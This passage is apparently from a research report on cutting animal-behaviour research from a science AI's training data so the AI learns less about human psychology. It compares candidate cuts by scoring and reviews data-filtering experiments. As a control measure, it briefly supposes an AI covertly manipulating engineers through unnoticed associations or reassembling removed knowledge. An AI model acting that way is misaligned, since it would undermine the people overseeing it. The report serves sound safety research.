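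Shaking may have alarmed the bees and made them better at telling smells apart, rather than making them pessimistic. It had its largest effect on an odour they had already learned to avoid, and no clear effect on the mixture halfway between the two training odours. Either explanation could account for that pattern.

In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) tried to settle the matter with bumblebees. They trained bees to enter one chamber for strong sugar water when a screen showed one colour, and another chamber for weaker sugar water when it showed a second. They then shook 16 bees, briefly trapped 16 under a sponge and left 16 alone. When the screen showed a colour in between, the stressed bees were less likely to enter the chamber for strong sugar water. Pessimism better explains this result than distraction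 or lack of hunger, which would have given the bees no reason to prefer the weaker reward. The experimenter knew which bees had been stressed, but it is hard to misjudge which chamber a bee has entered.

The evidence for optimism is weaker. In a 2016 experiment by Cwyn Solvi and colleagues, bumblebees that got an unexpected drop of sugar flew faster to an ambiguous colour. Baciadonna and colleagues describe a later study by Caroline Strang and Felicity Muth, in which bees given such a treat responded more to ambiguous colours but less to completely new ones. Optimistic bees would presumably respond more to both. When Strang and Muth changed the training so that the bees had less reason to avoid colours similar to the unrewarded one, the treat made no difference.

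#### Bumblebees that roll balls

Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, let 45 bumblebees walk to food along a clear path with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed ones on the other. Over 18 days the bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times, and one bee did so 117 times. Before rolling their first ball, the bees showed no significant preference for either side. Afterwards, they made 1,467 visits to the loose balls and 952 to the fixed ones.

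In another experiment, 42 bees spent time in a yellow chamber and a blue one, only one of which contained balls. When the researchers later offered both chambers empty, the bees were more likely to choose a colour if they had found balls there. The effect was statistically significant, although the bees' strong general preference for yellow makes it harder to see.

The researchers considered several practical reasons why the bees might roll balls. The bees never probed the balls for nectar, and they kept rolling them after finding plenty of food elsewhere. They rolled the balls in all directions, so they were probably not clearing a path. The males made 16 attempts to mate during the experiment, all with females rather than balls.

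These results are good evidence that bees find rolling balls rewarding, but they can't show that bees enjoy it in the way a child enjoys a swing. All 45 bees in the first experiment came from one colony, and nobody knows what the behaviour is for. The fruit fly researcher Wolf-Dietmar Hütteroth called its benefit "the million dollar question" in an interview with Quaglia (2022), in *Do bees play?*

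#### What these papers reveal about people

How researchers write about bees matters more to the developer than whether bees have feelings. Bateson and colleagues' paper begins with the finding that unhappy people expect bad outcomes. Chittka and colleagues describe male flies that seek out alcohol after going without mating, and ask readers to imagine such situations among people. An AI could learn from papers like these that a stressed engineer may expect the worst, even if its training data included no studies of vertebrates.

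The scoring rubric gives invertebrate behaviour as a whole only 2 points. Research on insect emotion probably deserves 5, with one point for laws of learning, one for shared theory and three for comparison with people. That is more than vertebrate learning, which scores 4, yet only the full cut removes research on insect emotion. The vertebrate cut would keep studies of pessimism in bees but remove studies of how redshanks feed. The developer should score insect emotion separately from other invertebrate behaviour.

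### Octopuses, crabs and the law

The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises cephalopods (such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps) as sentient, meaning that they can have feelings such as pain or pleasure. The original bill covered only vertebrates, according to the London School of Economics (2023). The government extended it after commissioning *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), which examined more than 300 studies.

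Birch and colleagues used eight criteria and rated how confident they were that each group of animals met them.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Has nerve cells that detect harm | Very high | High |
| Has brain regions that combine information | Very high | Very high |
| Has connections between the two | High | Low |
| Responds differently after painkillers or anaesthetics | High | Very high |
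| Weighs threats against rewards | Medium | Low |
| Protects injuries in flexible ways | Very high | Very high |
| Learns in ways that go beyond habituation | Very high | High |
| Seeks out painkillers when injured | High | Very low |

Birch and colleagues called the evidence "very strong" if an animal met at least seven criteria with high or very high confidence, and "strong" if it met at least five. Octopuses met seven and crabs met five. A low rating meant there was little good evidence either way, and they were never confident that an animal had failed a criterion.

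In a 2021 experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses that had acid injected into an arm groomed the spot and avoided the chamber where they were injected. They came to prefer a chamber where they received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, while octopuses that hadn't received acid did not. This suggests that relief from pain was rewarding. But *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* notes that the experiment lacked a group that got acid followed by salt water instead of lidocaine. Without that group, it is hard to rule out that injured octopuses would have preferred the second chamber even without lidocaine, perhaps because their pain was already fading.

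*Designing Brains for Pain* describes a much older experiment on octopuses, which normally learn within a few trials to push away an object that comes with an electric shock. After researchers removed the upper part of the brain, the animals kept accepting the object despite the shocks. They may have stopped feeling pain, or they may have felt it every time and been unable to learn from it.

The evidence on crabs is mixed too. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) injected crabs with acetic acid in one leg. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Morphine changed the crabs' behaviour in other ways but did not reduce these reactions. Barr and Elwood still think the crabs may feel pain, because the crabs directed their actions at the injected leg.

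The ratings depend a good deal on expert judgement. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), an update by the same team, lists octopuses and cuttlefish as meeting six criteria each. In an earlier draft, Schnell, Browning and colleagues had given octopuses seven and cuttlefish four. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* acknowledges that scientists still disagree about whether these animals are sentient.

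Researchers have to draw on the science of human consciousness to apply the criteria. Schnell and colleagues give more weight to kinds of learning that seem to require awareness in people, and note that people may learn simple associations without being aware of it. An AI might infer from this that it could shape an engineer's attitude to a design through pairings the engineer never noticed. Research on whether octopuses feel pain is therefore closely tied to human psychology, even though octopuses are very different from people.

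### Scents that protect maize

Plant research is much further from human psychology. Plants release volatile chemicals, which evaporate easily and drift through the air, and other organisms respond to them. Dodder, a parasitic vine, uses them to find plants to attack, and moths use them to choose where to lay their eggs.

Push–pull planting uses this to protect maize and sorghum from stem borers, moths whose caterpillars tunnel into the stalks. Researchers in East Africa and Britain surveyed more than 400 grasses to see which ones the moths liked, according to *Ecological management of cereal stemborers in African smallholder agriculture through behavioural manipulation*. The moths preferred to lay their eggs on Napier grass, so farmers plant it around the field to pull them away from the crop. Between the rows they grow a plant meant to repel the moths, usually Desmodium, which belongs to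 the bean family.

The moths also liked Sudan grass, but so many caterpillars survived on it that it could have become a breeding ground for the pest. Napier grass is a better trap. It releases its attractive scent about 100 times faster in the first hour after nightfall, when the moths are looking for somewhere to lay their eggs, and about 80% of the caterpillars that hatch on it die in its sticky sap.

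In early trials, a border of Napier grass alone raised maize yields by 1 to 1.5 tonnes per hectare. *Integrated Pest Management for Sustainable Intensification of Agriculture in Asia and Africa* reports that the full system has raised maize yields from 1 to 3.5 tonnes per hectare and sorghum yields from 1 to 3 tonnes. Scent isn't the only cause of these gains, since desmodium also adds up to 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare to the soil each year and suppresses witchweed, a parasite that attacks the roots of maize.

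Desmodium may not even repel moths. *The push–pull intercrop Desmodium does not repel, but intercepts and kills pests* describes tests with the fall armyworm, another moth that attacks maize. The researchers could not detect the supposed repellents around undamaged Desmodium, and in a wind tunnel its odour did not deter the moths from maize. Newly hatched caterpillars preferred Desmodium to maize, but none survived on it, and its stiff hairs impaled many older ones. *Desmodium volatiles in 'push-pull' cropping systems and protection against the fall armyworm* reports detecting 17 to 19 volatile chemicals, but they did not repel the moths in most tests.

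The original explanation could still be right for stem borers, which are different insects. A plant breeder needs to know which explanation is right, because the best Desmodium would be the most strongly scented if scent protects the maize, and the hairiest if the plant traps insects. *Push–Pull Intercropping Increases the Antiherbivore Benzoxazinoid Glycoside Content in Maize Leaf Tissue* suggests another possibility, that maize in these fields defends itself better.

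Researchers found these problems by watching moths and caterpillars. Plant research alone would have given them a list of chemicals and the crop yields. An AI with the vertebrate cut could help improve push–pull planting, because it would know about both plants and insects. With the full cut, it would know only about the plants and would probably repeat the original explanation.

### The dispute over plant learning

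If plants could learn, a developer might be able to remove all research on animal learning and let the AI learn the principles from botany. The best-known evidence for habituation in plants comes from *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas a short distance onto a soft surface. The plants soon stopped folding their leaves when dropped but still folded them when shaken, and about a month later they still did not respond to the drops. In 2018 Robert Biegler objected that the experiment had not properly ruled out fatigue, which does not count as habituation.

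The evidence that plants can learn associations is weaker. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light came on, either in the same arm or in the opposite one. When the seedlings reached the fork, the researchers used the fan alone. It influenced which way the trained plants grew but had no effect on untrained ones, as if the trained plants had learned where the light would appear.

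In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more plants and did not get this result. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel then compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain the failure to replicate the result. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of the idea that plants are conscious, cites a review of older studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. The evidence from peas is therefore too uncertain to replace well-established research on rats and bees.

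Writing about "plant intelligence" also brings back the psychology that a developer was trying to remove. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a review of how plants respond to past stress, has a heading about "Pavlov's rose" and defines conditioning using Pavlov's dog. *Debunking a myth* argues the opposite case but still explains how a dog learns to salivate at a bell and a rat learns to press a lever. A full cut that spared every botany paper would keep both.

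*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* suggests that the two sides mostly agree about what plants do and disagree about whether to call it cognition. If so, the developer could remove this small literature and the AI would lose very little botany, because ordinary papers on plant physiology also report how plants respond to wounds, vibrations and scents.

### How well the replacements meet each need

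Knowledge of insect pests comes directly from invertebrate research, so in this area that research is not a substitute. An AI that kept this research could work on screwworm control, mating disruption and push–pull planting about as well as one with unrestricted biology.

Pollination also depends on behaviour. Growers use bumblebees to pollinate greenhouse crops, and the bees handle flowers faster as they gain experience. Predators can disrupt pollination without killing many bees. When hornets attack, honeybees retreat to the nest and perform fewer of the dances that send other workers out to forage. Bumblebees that have encountered imitation crab spiders on flowers later avoid some safe flowers. An AI that knew only how many bees were in an orchard would overestimate the fruit crop when predators were around.

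Invertebrate and plant research is a weak substitute for research on the vertebrates that conservationists move or breed. An AI that had studied bees could suggest teaching lizards to avoid cane toads, but it would not know which kinds of training had failed in the wild. A similar problem arises in rodent control. Research on insects that avoid bait might lead an AI to suspect bait shyness in rats, but the AI would not know how long a rat remembers bait that made it sick.

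Invertebrate and plant research is almost useless for farming cattle, pigs and poultry. A farmer needs to know how far apart turkeys like to stand, what a pig will chew instead of another pig's tail, and whether a cow understands a virtual fence. The answers are specific to each species. Insect research could supply a general theory of emotion, but that is the part that reveals most about people.

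Farmed crustaceans are an exception, because research on them is invertebrate research, but the AI would still have little of it to draw on. Shrimp farms around the world commonly cut off the eyestalks of breeding females to make them breed sooner. Yet for penaeid shrimps, the group that includes most farmed shrimps, Birch and colleagues had high confidence in only one of their eight criteria, because hardly anyone had studied these shrimps.

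## Choosing where to cut: a worked comparison

Insect and plant research can replace only a little of what conservationists and livestock farmers would lose, so the developer still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for how much safety. Someone who judges the cuts by general impression can easily reach the answer they already wanted. A scoring procedure still requires judgement, but it lets other people see each judgement, change it and check whether the answer changes.

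### A procedure that others can repeat

The procedure below is a simple form of multi-criteria decision analysis, which governments use to compare options when they have several aims.

1. List the tasks the AI is for, such as planning the release of captive-bred animals.
2. For each task, mark which branches of behaviour research it needs.
3. Score how much of that knowledge each cut keeps, from 0 to 100.
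4. Score how much information about people each cut removes, also from 0 to 100.
5. Weight the two scores and add them up. Then change the weights and the most doubtful scores, and see whether the same cut still wins.

The same people shouldn't do every step. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, advises having experts judge how well each option performs and decision-makers supply the preferences. Here, ecologists and vets would score usefulness, people who know some psychology would score the information about people, and the developer would set the weights.

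Another British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against basing weights on importance alone. A criterion's weight should reflect how much the gap between the best and worst options matters. If all the cars a family is considering are about equally safe, safety should count for little in the choice, however much the family cares about it. The developer should therefore ask how much difference it would make to remove all behaviour research rather than keep it all. Someone who greatly fears human models might still give that concern a low weight if they think the AI will learn most of the same things from computer science and the rest of biology.

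### Conservation: counting the problems each cut affects

Berger-Tal and colleagues found 106 mentions of behaviour problems in reports on animal translocations. The counts below are converted from their percentages.

| Type of problem | Mentions | Research under the middle cut | Research under the vertebrate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 48 | Kept | Removed, but tracking data remain |
| Learning | 17 | Removed | Removed |
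| Foraging | 11 | Kept | Removed |
| Competition | 9 | Removed | Removed |
| Social behaviour | 9 | Removed | Removed |
| Other | 12 | Kept | Removed |

The middle cut affects 35 of the 106 mentions (17 + 9 + 9), or 33%. The vertebrate cut affects all except the 3 that concerned invertebrates, so about 103, or 97%. Tracking data might partly make up for the loss in at most 48 of those. The AI would have what it needs for only 3 of the 106 problems if the data were no help, and for 51 if they were a perfect replacement. The midpoint is 27, or 25%.

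Even the midpoint may be generous. Satellite tags would show that a released bird had left the area. They would also show the opposite problem, which managers met in Peru when white-winged guans stayed at the release site instead of spreading out to link isolated populations. But managers wouldn't learn from the tags that they could try recorded calls to keep the first species in place or to draw the guans out.

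The light cut affects far fewer problems. It would remove research relevant to the Hawaiian monk seals that became too used to people, and to a group of Barbary macaques, seized from illegal pet traders, whose social behaviour had developed slowly. Berger-Tal and colleagues did not count such cases separately. If there were 5 such cases, the AI would keep what it needs for 95% of the problems.

These are illustrative counts, not measured losses. They probably understate the harm from the middle cut. Berger-Tal and colleagues point out that managers more easily notice animals leaving than most other behaviour problems, so learning and social problems may be more common than reported.

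The AI could still be useful to conservationists despite a low percentage. About 600 of the difficulties in the reports concerned the animals themselves, their habitat or other species. The middle cut would affect roughly 6% of those, and the vertebrate cut 17%. Managers mentioned the poor quality of release sites 77 times, and the AI could still help them assess sites under any cut.

### Four needs and four cuts

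The table scores each cut by how much of behaviour research's contribution it keeps, where 100 means all of it. The conservation scores come from the counts above, with tracking data treated as half as good as research on movement. The other scores are rough judgements, which readers with better information can replace.

| Need | Light cut | Middle cut | Vertebrate cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
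| Conservation | 95: loses primates and animals' responses to people | 67: loses training, territories and social bonds | 25: shows where animals go but not why | 23: also loses invertebrates |
| Pest management | 100: loses almost nothing | 85: loses bait shyness in rats | 75: loses rodents but keeps insects | 20: loses insect mating and bait avoidance |
| Livestock welfare | 75: loses mood tests and research on handling | 40: loses virtual fences and many demand tests | 15: keeps little beyond health and yield | 10: also loses farmed shrimp |
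| Ecology | 95: loses primates | 80: loses territories and fights over food | 50: keeps counts and forecasts but loses foraging and fear | 40: also loses pollinators |
| **Average** | **91** | **68** | **41** | **23** |

The scoring rubric gives a total of 40 points to the eight branches that at least one cut removes. The light cut removes 28 of these points (70%), the middle cut 36 (90%), the vertebrate cut 38 (95%) and the full cut all 40. Adding up the points is crude because it treats each branch as if it contained the same number of papers. Doubling the points for shared theory changes none of these percentages by more than two percentage points.

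### Two developers, two answers

Suppose one developer worries most about the AI modelling humans, and gives 80% of the weight to withholding information about people and 20% to usefulness. Another mainly wants a useful biology tool and reverses those weights. The first developer's total for the light cut is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 91, or about 74.

| Option | Information withheld | Usefulness kept | Total for the developer who fears human models | Total for the developer who wants a useful tool |
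|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Light cut | 70 | 91 | 74 | **87** |
| Middle cut | 90 | 68 | **86** | 72 |
| Vertebrate cut | 95 | 41 | 84 | 52 |
| Full cut | 100 | 23 | 85 | 39 |

The developer who wants a useful tool should choose the light cut. The other developer can rule out the light cut but can't choose among the rest on these scores, which are too rough for a gap of one or two points to mean anything.

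The light cut scores best if withholding information gets between about 11% and 54% of the weight, the middle cut from there up to about 82%, and the full cut above that. The vertebrate cut never scores best, because it loses much more usefulness than the middle cut and withholds very little more information. Going from no cut to the light cut withholds 8 points of information for each point of usefulness lost. That figure falls to 0.9 points between the light and middle cuts, and to 0.2 between the middle and vertebrate cuts.

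This assumes that filters work perfectly. Suppose instead that a filter for topics such as learning or emotion misses 20% of what it should remove, while a filter for species names misses 5%. For the developer who fears human models, the middle cut's score then drops from 86 to 71, while the vertebrate cut scores about 80 and the full cut about 81. These scores ignore any usefulness of the papers that slip through. That developer should therefore test the filters before choosing a cut.

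The best cut also depends on what the AI is for. If it will only do pest management, the vertebrate cut scores highest for the developer who fears human models, with 91 points to the middle cut's 89. If it will only advise on livestock welfare, the developer who wants a useful tool should make no cut. For that use, the developer who fears human models would get the highest total from the full cut, which leaves the AI with a usefulness score of 10.

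Nobody should build that AI, but weighted totals can produce such results because a very good score on one aim makes up for a very bad score on another. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting minimum scores and dropping any option that falls below them. If the developer required at least 50 for each of the four needs, only the light cut and no cut would remain. A developer who found the light cut too risky would then have to drop livestock welfare from the list of tasks, which would make the middle cut eligible again.

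If insect emotion, which only the full cut removes, counts as a separate branch with 5 points, the middle cut's share of the points falls from 90% to 80%. The full cut then leads by 7 points for the developer who fears human models. The developer can also adjust the middle cut to remove insect emotion. This raises its share to 91% and puts it back in first place by a point or two, with almost no loss of usefulness.

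### Alternatives to deleting a field

#### Facts from human specialists

Under the middle cut, a manager could ask a reptile specialist how monitor lizards learn to avoid toads, then give the AI the answer for that one task. AI models can work well with facts they did not learn in training. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which software had replaced most names with placeholders. The models could recall almost no facts about the world, but when given passages from Wikipedia, one of them answered 44.9% of a set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for a matching model trained on ordinary text.

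In conservation this would require little extra work, since Berger-Tal and colleagues already recommend consulting behavioural ecologists when planning a translocation. But managers shouldn't wait for the AI to ask, because an AI that had never read about territories would be no quicker to suspect a behaviour problem than the people who first tried to move Stephens' kangaroo rats.

The main weakness is that the supplied facts can reintroduce the information that was left out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model still did well on questions about the subject when given a passage containing the answer. They suggest that a company could keep such knowledge in a database and let the AI use it only when working for trusted users. This makes sense when the danger is a malicious user, but it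 helps much less when the danger is the AI itself, because the AI reads whatever a trusted user gives it.

A specialist who explained how scientists protected nests in New Zealand would also explain how to make someone ignore a real signal. If specialists wrote freely, their notes would also show the AI how its users reason and what they find convincing. A standard form would limit this by restricting specialists to the species, what it responds to, how it responds and for how long. The developer should also delete the forms after each task and keep them out of later training, or the AI could gradually rebuild the missing knowledge of animal behaviour.

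#### A separate model for video or sound

A narrow model could analyse video of the animals and pass only short labels to the science AI. *Prompting-MammAlps* (Gabeff, Maquignaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for wildlife cameras in the Alps. Its video model labels each animal's species and behaviour, and the age and sex of deer. Another program then searches the labels. A label such as "red deer, adult female, foraging" reveals almost nothing about people.

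But the labels are often wrong. The researchers tested the system with 135 searches, such as one for a young red deer suckling. It scored 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed videos and wrong ones. When the same search program used labels that people had checked, it scored 0.87, so most of the errors came from the video model. Even perfect labels would leave out explanations. A farmer could learn from them that one pig was chewing another's tail, but not that straw might stop it.

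More ambitious models are built to identify what an animal wants, which brings back the original problem. The cat model that Hu and colleagues adapted from a general one, for example, contains a lot of information about people, and some of it could reach the science AI if the model could write to it freely. A developer who used such a model should restrict its answers to a fixed list. The cat model might not need many kinds of data, since it identified the right intention 70% of the time from video alone and 71% with sound and motion-sensor data added.

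#### Rewriting the papers

The developer could also have software rewrite each paper to keep the finding and remove the comparison with people. Comparisons and data about people account for 18 of the rubric's 40 points, so perfect rewriting would withhold 45% of the information and reduce usefulness very little. Applying it to the papers left after the light cut would raise the share withheld from 70% to about 78%.

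Rewriting on this scale is possible. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a large language model to rewrite every document in a collection of web pages. But such a model contains knowledge about people and might add some of it to the text. *DataOrchestra* (2026) includes instructions for a rewriting model not to change the substance of a text or add knowledge to it. Those instructions would be hard to follow here, because the comparison with people is sometimes part of the substance, as in research on "depression-like behaviour" in mice.

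Deleting a statement also doesn't delete all the evidence of what it said. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun et al., 2026) removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and physics, and found that this did not eliminate all signs of the fact from the training text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested a commercial tool that strips personal details from text, and found that 74% of the original information in a set of medical notes could still be inferred after the tool had processed them.

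Models can piece such traces together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model inferred that the city was Paris. An AI that read hundreds of rewritten papers on rat learning, along with ordinary texts on how similar rat and human brains are, could infer the missing comparison in much the same way. Rewriting is therefore better at removing data about people, such as farmers' answers to a questionnaire, than at hiding a general law that applies to people.

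A simpler method is to cut the offending passages without replacing them, so that no model that knows about people is needed to write new text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that removing individual words or pieces of words did less damage to a model's other abilities than removing whole documents.

#### A module that can be switched off

The developer could avoid choosing one cut for every task by training the AI on behaviour research but storing most of what it learns in a separate part of the network, called a module. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). When the model trains on one of these subjects, the changes go mainly to that subject's module. Switching the module off removes most of the model's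 ability in that subject. A company could turn the behaviour module on for a reserve manager and off for an engineer.

The method works well even with poor labels, which would be useful because existing subject headings sort behaviour research badly. When only half the training data had labels, the model with its modules off did about as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model with 60% of the training. For a model trained on filtered data, the figure was 85%, because the filter had not removed the unlabelled documents.

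Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, as research on animal emotion overlaps with human psychology. The module would also remain part of the system, so a thief or a careless employee could switch it back on. And whenever it was switched on to help a farmer, the AI would regain any knowledge of people stored in the module while writing advice for a person to judge.

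## Removing the material and testing what was lost

The comparison of cuts depends on the assumptions that a developer can remove a branch of research cleanly and that an AI without it will be worse at predicting people. Researchers have tested the first assumption on medicine, biology and viral proteins, but nobody appears to have tested either on animal behaviour.

### How filtering works

Filtering starts with defining what to remove. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from web text and tried to keep biology, so they had to decide where biochemistry belonged. They kept it. A developer who chose the middle cut would have to make similar decisions about borderline papers such as the whooping crane study.

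Nobody can read billions of pages, so researchers label a sample, usually with help from a large language model, and use it to train a small classifier that labels the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents. The people who score papers for the rubric could check such labels but couldn't produce enough of them. But the labels can be coarse. Rathi and Radford's token filters were only slightly less effective when the classifier learned from labels for whole sentences or documents.

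The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target, which raises recall, but it usually also deletes more harmless text, which lowers precision. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter for hazardous biology had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. Suppose a million biology papers include 20,000 that the developer wants to remove. At those rates, the filter would catch 19,600 of them and also delete about 25,000 papers that the developer wanted to keep.

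O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much because they were more worried about missing dangerous documents than about deleting harmless ones. They also tried a gentler version, in which a word list picked out suspicious documents and a classifier checked only those. In the last phase of training, this reduced the share of documents deleted from 9.36% to 4.96%. A behaviour filter would need the classifier, since a word list containing "reward" and "learning" would also flag textbooks on reinforcement learning.

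The developer can then delete whole documents or only the unwanted tokens. Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. In one, the model could read medical words but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical word, which kept the model from reading the word but left gaps in the sentences. Either method could filter out a pest-control manual's page on bait shyness and keep its pages on traps.

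Finally, the developer trains the model, often after replacing the filtered-out text with other text, and tests it on the removed subject, neighbouring subjects and everything else.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers often measure what a model knows about a subject by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Loss is hard to interpret because small improvements near the end of training take a lot of computing. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert it to a compute penalty, the share of training compute effectively wasted on a subject:

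compute penalty = 1 − (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss / compute actually used)

Suppose that unfiltered models have a loss on ecology text of 4 × C^(−0.1), where C is the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, an unfiltered model reaches a loss of 2.52 and a filtered model reaches 2.70. An unfiltered model would have reached 2.70 with 51 units, so the penalty is 49%. The filtered model's loss is only 7% higher, but on ecology text that is equivalent to losing about half the compute.

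Rathi and Radford express the same idea as a slowdown. If an unfiltered model needs a thirtieth of the compute to do as well as the filtered one, the slowdown is 30-fold and the penalty is about 97%.

### What the closest experiments found

#### Medicine without biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Removing whole documents slowed the largest model's learning of medicine about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens slowed it about 7,000-fold. Filtering tokens also slightly lowered the model's scores on biology questions but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

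The harm to biology may be larger than those scores suggest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran similar experiments on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They measured loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the correct answer and can reveal missing knowledge even when the model still picks the same answer. In their largest model, filtering documents raised the loss by 1.27 on medical answers and 0.44 on biology answers. Filtering tokens raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. The increase for biology was about a third of that for medicine, although general questions were barely affected. Both filters removed a fifth of the text, so a narrower filter might do less harm. Ecology overlaps with animal behaviour much as biology overlaps with medicine, and counting right answers could miss similar damage to ecology.

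#### Biology without its neighbours

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. Their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on those subjects often contain some biology.

They also tested gradient masking, erasing the part of the network reserved for biology when training ended. The method otherwise works much like the switchable module that Roland and colleagues built.

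| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Where the figures are negative, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because they spent more of their training on history, geography and culture.

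The strict filter harmed neighbouring subjects far more than the weak one did, but left the model knowing only slightly less biology. A developer who deleted ecology papers because some of them mention behaviour could likewise harm the model's knowledge of ecology without removing much more of its knowledge of behaviour. Even the weak filter did some harm, because medicine is harder for a model to learn if it knows no biology. For the same reason, a model that knew nothing about animal behaviour would probably be slightly worse at ecology, even if the filter kept every ecology paper.

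#### Nested cuts in protein models

The study closest in design to a comparison of the four cuts is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which used models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect people. Wider filters removed proteins from progressively more viruses, and the widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms.

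Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but reduced performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. In the worked comparison of cuts, the vertebrate cut similarly withholds only slightly more than the middle cut. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

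#### Whether the results would hold for behaviour

These models were small. The largest, which O'Brien and colleagues trained, had 6.9 billion parameters. Several of the studies found that filtering worked better as models grew, and Roland and colleagues saw this continue up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large ones learn more about specific subjects. The trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a removed subject from the few examples a filter misses.

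A more basic difference is that the researchers in all these experiments tested the model on the subject they had removed. The developer of a restricted science AI would remove research on rats in the hope of making the AI worse at predicting what engineers will do. The filter could remove everything the AI would have learned about rats without making it any worse at predicting engineers.

### An experiment on animal behaviour

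#### The models

Researchers could settle much of this by training a matched set of models. The set would include one model each with no cut, the light cut, the middle cut, the vertebrate cut and the full cut. All five would learn from the same sciences, with human psychology, fiction and social media removed.

The experiment would need two more models for comparison. One would get the no-cut text plus human psychology, to show how well a model of that size can predict people when its developers hide nothing. The other would lose a random selection of biology papers, equal in length to what the middle cut removes, because a model might do worse just because it has less biology to read. All seven should use the same amount of compute. Any replacement text should come from a subject that none of the tests cover, or it could improve the scores, as extra history articles did for Shilov and colleagues.

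Behaviour research would make up only a small part of the training text, but removing it could still have a measurable effect. Each of the four subjects that Roland and colleagues removed made up about 0.25% of their training text, and they could still measure the loss. Training every model at three sizes, with three runs of each, would take 63 runs and would show whether the differences grow with model size and whether they exceed the chance variation between runs.

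#### Testing usefulness

Each applied need should have its own test, with questions drawn from sources that none of the models were trained on. Half the questions should require behaviour research and half should not. *PreUnlearn* (2026) describes a method for checking what a model loses when developers remove its knowledge of a subject. It likewise measures damage to closely related subjects separately from damage to unrelated ones.

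| Need | A question that requires behaviour research | A neighbouring question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Why might released birds leave good habitat, and what could keep them there? | Does this site have enough food and water for the species? |
| Pest management | Rats have stopped eating a bait. How can you tell why? | Which genes make rats resistant to warfarin? |
| Livestock welfare | What would reduce tail biting in a bare pen? | How much ammonia harms a turkey's lungs? |
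| Ecology | Why might culling badgers increase TB on nearby farms? | How fast will a species with these growth and dispersal rates spread? |

A successful cut would lower scores in the middle column and leave those in the last column alone.

Researchers could adapt an existing test from conservation. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, asked five language models about 21,955 species on the Red List, an international catalogue of extinction risk. The models, which were current in mid-2025, averaged 94.9% on classifying species into groups such as orders and families, 46.4% on identifying threats, 45.6% on naming the countries where a species lives and 27.2% on its risk category. Newer models would probably do better, but scoring the tasks separately would still be useful, because removing animal behaviour could damage a model's judgement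 about threats without affecting its ability to classify species.

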